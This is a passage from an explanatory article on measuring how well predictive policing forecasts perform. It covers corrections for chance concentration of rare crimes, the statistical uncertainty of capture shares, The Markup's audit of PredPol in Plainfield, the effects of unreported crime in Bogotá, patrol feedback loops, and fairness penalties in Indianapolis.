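Wheeler doubts that even the assault ranking justifies hot-spot patrols. The area under the curve measures the ranking across the whole city, but patrols can reach only a few places. With 150 areas flagged, PAI was about 3, so the list captured about 9% of homicides (14). A typical area on the list would have a homicide about once every 13 years. Wheeler suggests plotting the number of homicides captured against the number of areas flagged, because counts show more clearly than percentages how few homicides the flagged areas capture. If police had to patrol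 1,000 areas to capture enough homicides, Wheeler would no longer call it hot-spot policing.

Patrols to prevent homicides could be worthwhile even though homicides are rare, because each one does so much harm. On the Pittsburgh price list, a homicide costs $10.5 million. If patrols prevented a quarter of the homicides in Wheeler's top 150 areas, the benefit would be about $200,000 per area per year, enough to pay for patrols in about 25 cells the size of Pittsburgh's. But the 25% estimate from Pittsburgh is for serious violent crime in general, and the trial's figures imply no difference in homicides. Preventing the many stabbings and other assaults in these areas is a better reason to patrol them, and any homicides prevented would be a further benefit.

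### How chance concentrates rare crimes

London's 147 homicides could occur in at most 147 of its 4,831 areas, or 3.0%, even if every area had the same risk. Finding all of them in 3% of areas would therefore not show that homicide is concentrated. *Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2021) gives a similar example for New York, where 300 homicides a year can occur on at most 0.25% of the city's 120,000 street segments.

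The Poisson distribution gives the concentration to expect from chance alone. If M crimes fall independently on N equally risky areas, the average is λ = M/N crimes per area, and the share of areas with exactly j crimes is about

P(j) = e^(−λ) λ^j ÷ j!

If crimes fell at random across areas, with an average of λ per area, the share of areas with at least one crime would be 1 − e^(−λ). For the London homicides, λ is 0.030, so about 145 areas would have a homicide, and about two of those would have more than one.

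The same distribution gives the whole hindsight curve. Areas with j or more crimes make up a share P(j or more) of the city and contain a share P(j − 1 or more) of the crime. With an average of one crime per area, for example, 26% of areas have two or more crimes, and they contain 63% of the crime. Half of the crime occurs in 20% of the areas, even though all areas are equally risky. Chalfin and colleagues found the same 20% when they simulated 1,000 crimes on 1,000 street segments.

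If every area had the same risk, London's 590 knife homicides over ten years would have fallen in about 555 areas, with two or more in about 33 of them. They actually fell in 523 areas, with two or more in 57. The extra repeats suggest that some areas are more dangerous than others. Every homicide fell within 11% of the areas, but chance would produce most of this apparent concentration.

Hipp and Kim (2016), in *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes*, showed that choosing street segments in hindsight can exaggerate how concentrated crime is. Across 42 southern Californian cities, the 5% of segments with the most aggravated assaults in a given year had, on average, 94% of that year's assaults. The 5% with the most assaults in the previous year had only 29% of the given year's assaults.

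Chalfin and colleagues object that the second figure, 29%, mixes concentration with persistence. If a large store moves across town and its shoplifters follow, crime is as concentrated as before, but last year's ranking misses the new location. This is a fair criticism of the 29% as a measure of concentration, but the 29% is still the more useful figure for police because it is a point on the trade-off curve for last year's map.

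### Three corrections for chance

Bernasco and Steenbeek, Mohler and co-authors, and Chalfin and colleagues have each proposed a way to correct measures of concentration for small numbers of crimes.

Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, start from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For crime, the coefficient G is twice the area under the hindsight curve, minus 1. It is 0 if every place has the same number of crimes and close to 1 if they all occur in one place. With fewer crimes than places, 0 is impossible, since some places must have none. Bernasco and Steenbeek therefore replace the diagonal with a steeper line, the curve that would result if every crime were in a different place. For c crimes and n places, the corrected coefficient is

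G′ = max(n/c, 1) × (G − 1) + 1

In The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments, the uncorrected coefficient was 0.86 for 7,135 assaults and 0.73 for 37,121 break-ins. The correction lowered the assault coefficient to 0.72 and left the break-in coefficient unchanged, so the two crimes were about equally concentrated.

The weakness of G′ is that random crimes don't spread themselves out so neatly. Chalfin and colleagues calculate that if 100 crimes fall at random on 1,000 street segments, there is a 99.3% chance that at least two share a segment. Their own correction uses random scattering as the baseline:

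marginal concentration = share of places needed under random scattering − share actually needed

Marginal concentration is the share of places that would contain a fixed part of the crime, such as half, by chance, averaged over many simulations, minus the share that actually contains it. If half of the crime would occupy 10% of places by chance but actually occupies 4%, the marginal concentration is 6 percentage points. Chalfin and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of leaving out places without crime. In the simulation with 1,000 crimes on 1,000 segments, half of the crime still occurred on only about a third of the remaining segments, so the shortcut removes only part of the bias.

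Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, instead estimate how unequal the underlying crime rates are. They assume that each area has a constant rate, that chance determines its actual count, and that the rates across areas follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. Let μ be the average number of crimes per area and r = μ ÷ (μ + k), where a smaller k means more unequal rates. The probability that an area has y crimes is then

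P(y) = (1 − r)^k × r^y × Γ(k + y) ÷ [Γ(k) × y!]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. After finding the k that best fits the counts, they calculate the share of total risk in the riskiest share p of areas:

L(p) = 1 − (1/ν) ∫₀^(1−p) F⁻¹(s) ds

Here ν is the average rate and F⁻¹(s) is the rate below which a share s of the areas fall. The corresponding Gini coefficient is again twice the area under the curve, minus 1.

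In a simulation with 1,000 cells, the riskiest 5% had 22% of the risk. The fitted curve came close to this after a few hundred crimes, while the ordinary hindsight figure took several thousand. The method did worse when crimes strongly triggered others soon afterwards, estimating the share at 43% even with 5,000 crimes. Removing the crimes that were probably triggered lowered the estimate to 20%.

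Massey and colleagues published counts of London stabbings that are detailed enough to try all three corrections. The last column shows the values expected if the same number of assaults had fallen at random on equally risky areas.

| Measure | Actual assaults | Random assaults |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, uncorrected | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| G′ | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Gini coefficient of the fitted rates | 0.51 | Near 0 |
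| Share of areas with half of the assaults | 11.2% | 15.9% |

The marginal concentration is 4.7 percentage points. G′ would be 0.44 even if risk were equal everywhere, so it corrects for only part of the effect of chance. The fitted rates correct for nearly all of it if the gamma distribution describes the real rates well.

None of these methods can detect unequal risk in the 97 knife homicides of 2017/18. The uncorrected Gini coefficient is 0.98, but G′ is exactly 0 because no area had two homicides. The marginal concentration is also about 0, and the fitted rates are equal. The stabbing counts show that homicide risk differed greatly between areas, but one year of homicides has too few repeats to reveal it.

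### Why hindsight is unfair to good forecasts

The bias affects hindsight curves but not the curve of a forecast. Suppose all areas have equal risk and an analyst flags the first 3% in alphabetical order. On average, those areas will have 3% of the homicides, or about 4.4 of the 147. This is true however rare the crime is, because the analyst chose the areas without knowing where homicides would occur. The curve of an uninformative forecast therefore lies on the diagonal on average, while the hindsight curve for the same homicides reaches 100% at 3% of the areas.

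PEI* divides one curve by the other, so it is too harsh on forecasts of rare crimes. The invented city from the Seattle section shows the size of the problem, here without its flare-ups. It has 50 cells with an expected 0.4 crimes a week and 950 with 0.01, for a total of 29.5. The expected number of cells with at least one crime is

50 × (1 − e^(−0.4)) + 950 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) = 16.5 + 9.5 = 26

So in a typical week, 2.6% of the cells contain every crime. A forecaster who knows all the true rates would flag 26 of the 50 risky cells and capture 26 × 0.4 = 10.4 crimes on average, or 35%. No forecast could be expected to do better, but its PEI* is only about 0.35. The score improves if the forecast period is longer:

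| Forecast period | Area share | Known-risk curve | Hindsight curve, typical period | PEI* of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.6% | 35% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 1 week | 5% | 68% | 100% | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 2.6% | 35% | 41% | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 5% | 68% | 68% | 1.00 |

The forecaster has the same knowledge in the first and last rows. Over a year, luck largely averages out and the hindsight curve falls towards the known-risk curve. PEI* values are therefore comparable only between forecasts of the same crimes over the same period.

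In London, the best 150 areas in hindsight contained all 147 homicides, so Wheeler's assault ranking had a PEI* of only about 0.09 at 150 areas. This doesn't show how much a better forecast could gain, because the known-risk curve for homicide may be far below 100% at that point.

The method of Mohler and co-authors allows a fairer comparison because its L(p) estimates the known-risk curve. By this estimate, the riskiest 5% of areas in London have about 21% of the stabbing risk, while the 5% with the most stabbings in hindsight had 30% of the stabbings. A forecast that captured 15% of a similar year's stabbings in 5% of areas would have a PEI* of 0.50, but it would have captured nearly three quarters of what a forecaster who knew the rates could expect.

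### How precise is a capture share?

With few crimes, a forecast's curve can be well above or below its long-run average by luck. If M crimes occur independently and a forecast captures a share q of them, the standard error is approximately

SE = √(q(1 − q) ÷ M)

For a capture share of 20% with 147 homicides, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 6.5 points, so the long-run capture share could plausibly be anywhere from 13.5% to 26.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many homicides, or nearly five years of data instead of 14 months.

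At about 150 areas, the forecast from stabbings captured 12% of knife homicides, and Wheeler's captured about 9% of all homicides. The margins of error are roughly 7 and 5 percentage points, so the difference doesn't show which ranking is better. PAI has the same relative uncertainty, so Wheeler's value of 3 at 150 areas could reflect a long-run value from about 1.5 to 4.6. With 30 areas flagged, each captured homicide adds 1.1 to PAI, which is why Wheeler's plot of PAI against the number of areas is jagged at the start.

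The formula is unreliable when a forecast captures very few crimes. The PAI of 29.5 in Portland was based on a single captured burglary, and an exact calculation gives it a 95% interval from below 1 to nearly 150.

The formula also assumes that crimes are independent. If one killing leads to a revenge killing nearby, the two give less information than two unrelated homicides, and the true margin is wider. Resampling the data is one way to allow for this, but the choice of what to resample matters. For the Gini coefficient, Bernasco and Steenbeek recommend the jackknife, which leaves out one place at a time:

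Var(G) = [(n − 1)/n] × Σ (G₍ₖ₎ − Ḡ)²

where G₍ₖ₎ is the coefficient without place k and Ḡ is the average of these values. This suits a study that has sampled places from a larger population. A test of forecasts usually covers the whole city but only a limited stretch of time, so it makes more sense to resample periods.

### Comparing two models on the same crimes

Two models tested on the same crimes usually capture many of the same ones, and those shared crimes don't help to tell the models apart. If model A captures 30 of 147 homicides and model B captures 22, including 18 that both capture, treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 5.4 percentage points with a standard error of 4.4. The standard error falls to 2.7 points when it is based on the 16 homicides that only one model captured, 12 by A and 4 by B. In an exact test, 16 tosses of a fair coin would split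 at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 with a probability of 7.7%, which is suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold.

Researchers can also compare two models period by period. Adepeju and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between the models' capture shares for each day, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one model. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* points out that the test assumes the difference in accuracy doesn't depend on how much crime there is. The test also works poorly if the models tie in most periods. London had only two or three homicides a week, so in many weeks both models' short lists of areas would capture none.

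Testing many pairs of models makes a false finding more likely. The paper recommends a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The ten Pittsburgh models form 45 pairs, so comparing them all would lower the threshold for each pair from 5% to about 0.1%. Comparing each model only with the map of past crime would take nine tests and lower the threshold to about 0.6%.

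The bootstrap is better suited to rare crimes, because it can pool the counts before calculating any percentages. For a test that covers 60 weeks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 60 weeks at random from the test, allowing repeats, so that some weeks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pool the crimes from the drawn weeks and calculate both models' capture shares at the chosen cut-off.
3. Record the difference between the two models.
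4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Both models must use the same drawn weeks so that the comparison stays paired. Drawing whole weeks keeps linked crimes together if they happen in the same week. If revenge attacks often take longer, the analyst should draw blocks of several weeks. The analyst must fix the cut-off beforehand, because two noisy curves will usually separate somewhere along the axis by chance. Massey and colleagues had only one forecast year, so this method can't show how much their results would vary from year to year. They call for repeating the analysis for other periods and cities.

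Statisticians can also judge the predicted rates themselves instead of the ranking. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts*, adapt proper scoring rules to events scattered over space and time. Such a rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true rates. One example is the logarithmic score, which for a cell with predicted rate λ and y actual crimes is y ln λ − λ, apart from a term that is the same for every forecast. Doubling every predicted rate would leave a trade-off curve unchanged but would worsen the score of an accurate forecast. Adepeju and colleagues object that likelihood-based scores like this one are hard to interpret and don't measure a forecast's absolute performance. For example, a commander can't tell from a logarithmic score how many homicides a list of 150 areas would capture.

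## Plainfield and Bogotá: false alarms and unreported crime

The vertical axis of a trade-off curve shows the share of recorded crimes that fell in flagged places. It doesn't show how many flagged places had no crime or how many crimes the police never recorded. A forecast can therefore have a high curve even if nearly all of its flags are false alarms or it misses neighbourhoods where victims rarely call the police.

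### The Plainfield audit

The best-known figures on false alarms come from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. In 2018 its police department subscribed to forecasts from PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), the company behind the Los Angeles field trial. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the technology news organisation The Markup, found that fewer than one in 200 of these forecasts matched a reported crime.

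Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 forecasts, about 80 a day. Each predicted one of four crime categories in a box about 500 feet wide during a police shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters excluded 129 forecasts because officers had entered the box during the shift and might have prevented the crime, which left 23,631.

In The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023), a forecast counted as correct if police had a report of a crime in the right category, inside the box and during the shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the company by making each box at least 44% larger.

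| Category | Forecasts | Success rate | Reported crimes captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| All four categories | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 (10%) |

Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The contract listed fees of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. Guarino suggested the department could have spent the money on a summer mentoring programme. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

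### Why good forecasts can have low success rates

The success rate depends on how common the crime is as well as on how well the forecast ranks places. PAI is the crime density of the flagged area divided by that of the whole city, so when all cells are the same size,

crimes per flagged cell = crimes per cell citywide × PAI

When crime is rare, few cells have more than one crime in the same period, so the number of crimes per flagged cell is almost the same as the success rate. Better forecasting can raise PAI but can't change the citywide average number of crimes per cell.

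In Pittsburgh, the average cell had 0.004 serious violent crimes a week. The chronic hot spots in the control group had 0.09, for a PAI of about 21. Still, more than nine in ten weekly flags were false alarms. Over a period as short as one Plainfield shift, the same cells would have had about 0.006 crimes each, a success rate of 0.6%, which equals Plainfield's rate for robbery and aggravated assault. Yet by the Pittsburgh trial's estimates, these cells were well worth patrolling.

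A rough calculation suggests that the Plainfield forecasts for robbery and aggravated assault were several times better than chance, although The Markup concluded that the Plainfield forecasts were only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 470 boxes of the enlarged size. A box placed at random would have had a robbery or aggravated assault in about 0.05% of shifts, and the forecasts' success rate was about 12 times that. Some forecasts overlapped, so 32 of them matched only 20 different crimes. Counting each crime once lowers the ratio to about 7.

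The darts comparison fits burglary better. The forecasts captured eight of the 116 burglaries, and random boxes would have captured about four. With so few burglaries, the long-run ratio of forecast captures to random captures could be anywhere from about 1 to 4. As in the Reading and Slough test, some correct forecasts may also have been counted as misses because the burglary times were uncertain.

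The number of forecasts made a high success rate impossible. Plainfield had 80 forecasts a day but only about one crime a day in the four categories. Even if every crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on police use of data, objected that the shift-long windows were too imprecise to be useful. Halving the windows would have made the forecasts more precise but roughly halved the success rate.

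To show that the forecasts were useless, an audit would have to compare them with a simple alternative, such as a fixed map of past crime that flags the same number of boxes in the same shifts. If the map also captured 14% of robberies and assaults, the department paid for forecasts no better than an analyst could have produced. The audit did not include this test, but The Markup published its data and code, so a researcher could build the map from the early months and test it on the later ones.

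A forecast can also fail because patrols in the flagged places prevent too little crime to justify their cost. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured the effect of such patrols on crime, using PredPol boxes in an unnamed large US jurisdiction. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes the software forecast, which changed the boxes officers received. The company kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had received with similar ones they had not.

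The boxes averaged 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 box-shifts, so the success rate was below 1%. Sending the boxes to officers still prevented about three serious crimes for every 1,000 box-shifts, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. It is unclear whether this was worth the officers' time, because the jurisdiction did not record how long they spent in the boxes.

False alarms waste time and can also cause harm. David Weisburd, the criminologist behind the Seattle research, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime is "a destructive issue", because something bad could happen there. The harm depends mainly on what officers do when they arrive, since a walk around the block burdens residents less than a series of stops.

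### Crime forecasting after Geolitica

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. It had already bought HunchLab, the program from the Philadelphia experiment, in 2018.

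Stand-alone prediction products have largely receded, while forecasting continues inside broader police software, according to a 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing the same year. The European Union's ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but not forecasts about places alone.

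There is still little rigorous field evidence. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of an expert workshop, describes a review of 161 studies, only six of which reached the top class of evidence. Those six were randomised field studies that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The R Street Institute cites the Plainfield success rate to criticise commercial products, but its stronger objection is that it is hard to tell what the algorithms add to a well-drawn map of past crime.

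### When victims don't report

Every capture share so far comes from police records or calls to the police. Most crimes enter those records only if somebody reports them and an officer writes them down. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports, and police at the scene about 6%. In a US survey for 2018, victims said police knew of 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

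A low reporting rate does not distort the curve if it is the same everywhere. The problem is uneven reporting:

reported capture share = true capture share × (reporting rate in flagged cells ÷ citywide reporting rate)

Suppose a city has ten equal cells and the following crimes in a typical year:

| Cells | All crimes | Reporting rate | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 50% | 30 |
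| C and D | 110 | 10% | 11 |
| The other six | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Whole city | 200 | 25% | 50 |

A forecast trained on past reports flags A and B. It captures 60% of reported crime in 20% of the area, for a PAI of 3, but only 30% of all crime, for a PAI of 1.5. Flagging C and D instead would capture 55% of all crime. But that choice would capture only 22% of reported crime, hardly better than chance, so a researcher with only police records would reject it. More years of records would not reveal the mistake, because the test data would still leave out unreported crimes.

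### Bogotá: a simulation from victim surveys

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied unreported crime using a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce. The chamber asked roughly 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

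The largest errors are likely where many people are victims and few report the crime. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of them reported it, so reports came from about 2.3% of residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it, so reports came from 3.6% of residents. Police records would make Kennedy look more dangerous than Usaquén, although the survey shows the opposite.

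The researchers could not observe unreported crimes directly, so they simulated them:

1. They generated six years of crimes with a self-exciting model and matched the total in each district to its population and victimisation rate.
2. They randomly deleted crimes so that each district kept only its reported share.
3. They trained one forecasting model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only, using about four years of data for each.
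4. For each of 189 later days, they flagged the 50 riskiest cells, each one kilometre wide. This was about 5.7% of the city.
5. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

The model trained on all crimes flagged about the right number of cells in every district. The table shows what happened in four districts when the model had only reported crimes. The last column gives the average of the lowest true crime rates at which the model flagged a cell, in expected crimes per day. (The simulation used a scaled-down population, so only the comparison between districts matters.)

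| District | Reporting rate | Cells flagged, compared with true hot spots | Lowest true crime rate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 28% | 126% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | Too many | 0.32 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | Too few | 0.73 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A moving average made similar errors, so a simpler model does not solve the problem.

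Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of flagged cells per district closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong cells because it enlarged the random differences between them along with the totals. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and by chance victims report three in one cell and none in the other. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 13% gives estimates of 23 and 0.

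Poorer districts were not consistently at a disadvantage. Reporting rates were low in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and also in Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, where the rate was 17%. The pattern may differ in other cities.

The simulation treats the survey's reporting rates as exact, but they are estimates from small samples. If the sample was spread evenly, it included only about 65 victims per district, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Some of the gap between districts may be sampling error. The survey also recorded where victims lived, which is not always where the crime occurred. The results show how much damage reporting gaps of this size would do, but the true size of the gaps in Bogotá is less certain.

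Few cities have even this much information. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to audit records without a survey, by comparing each area with others that have similar crime patterns. A department could use an unusual result to decide where to look more closely, but the result does not show how many crimes are missing from the records.

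### How patrols change the test data

Once police act on a forecast, they alter the records that researchers later use to judge it. Patrols can prevent crime in flagged cells, which makes the forecast look worse. For example, a forecast might have captured 20 of 100 crimes without patrols. If patrols prevent 5 of those 20, it captures 15 of the remaining 95, and its capture share falls from 20% to 16%.

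Patrols can also add crimes to the records. If officers in the same cells prevent no crimes but find 20 drug offences that nobody would have reported, the forecast captures 40 of 120 crimes, or 33%. Its curve rises, although it ranks places no better than before.

Which effect is larger depends on the type of crime. Jabri found that patrols reduced robbery, assault, burglary and vehicle theft combined. Calls about shots fired rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling their usual average. This may be because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. The software used shots-fired calls as an input, so patrols could make a box look riskier in later forecasts.

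*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses this process in a model with two regions and one officer, who finds crime only in the region visited that day. In a simplified version, suppose region A has 60% of the crime and region B has 40%, and police start by dividing their time equally. They find 60% of their crimes in A, so they spend 60% of their time there in the next round. In that round they find 69% of their crimes in A, and in the following round 77%. Patrols keep shifting towards A although its share of crime never changes. If a department used several years of records, its patrols would shift more slowly, but in the same direction.

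Fitzpatrick and colleagues forecast serious violent crime in Pittsburgh partly because reports of it depend less on whether an officer is nearby. That choice limits the feedback from crimes that officers discover, but prevention can still affect the data. If patrols work, a flagged cell records less crime, and the model may direct officers elsewhere too soon. Testing forecasts on control cells that receive only normal policing, as in Pittsburgh, reduces both problems. Plainfield also provided an unusually clean test because the police ignored nearly all the forecasts.

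### The price of equal patrols

Patrols can affect groups of residents differently even if they prevent crime. In Jabri's study, arrests for serious violent crime in and around the boxes fell for white people but not for Black people. One response is to build a fairness requirement into the forecast, as *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) did for a self-exciting model in Indianapolis.

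Their method first calculates how much patrol each racial group receives. For group m, this is

pₘ = (average number of group members living in flagged cells) ÷ (number living in the city)

The fitting procedure then maximises

log-likelihood − χF

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits past crimes and F is the sum of the squared differences in pₘ between every pair of groups. If all groups receive the same patrol per person, F is 0. A larger χ makes the model give up more accuracy for equality. The model uses each cell's racial composition as an input, which lets the fitting procedure move flags from one neighbourhood to another.

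The team trained the models on crimes from 2012 and tested them on crimes from 2013, flagging the top 50 cells, each 300 metres wide, every day. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. With the penalty, patrols were nearly equal for robbery and vehicle theft, but Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary.

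The penalised model was much less accurate. Depending on the crime type, the ordinary model's PAI was 30% to 250% higher. Both flagged the same area, so the penalised model captured 23% to 71% fewer crimes. Its PAI still ranged from 6 to over 15, far better than chance. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In a hypothetical example, making patrols proportional to the population reduced the crimes captured from 30 to 17. Adding temporary hot spots in Pittsburgh spread patrols more widely with a loss of only 1.5 percentage points, but it was not intended to produce equality between racial groups.

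Mohler and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, note that the penalty could help or harm minority residents. It removes some bias if recorded crime is high in their neighbourhoods because of biased arrests, but it moves protection away from them if they really are victims more often. The measure is also based on where people live rather than whom officers stop. The penalised model moved some flags downtown, where officers may mostly meet people who live elsewhere in the city.

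Uneven reporting also makes the penalty's effect on accuracy uncertain, because the study measured it with recorded crime. If people reported crime 30% more often in the ordinary model's cells than in the penalised model's, a 30% lead in PAI would disappear once unreported crimes were counted. If they reported it less often in the ordinary model's cells, the penalty would reduce accuracy by more than the study found.
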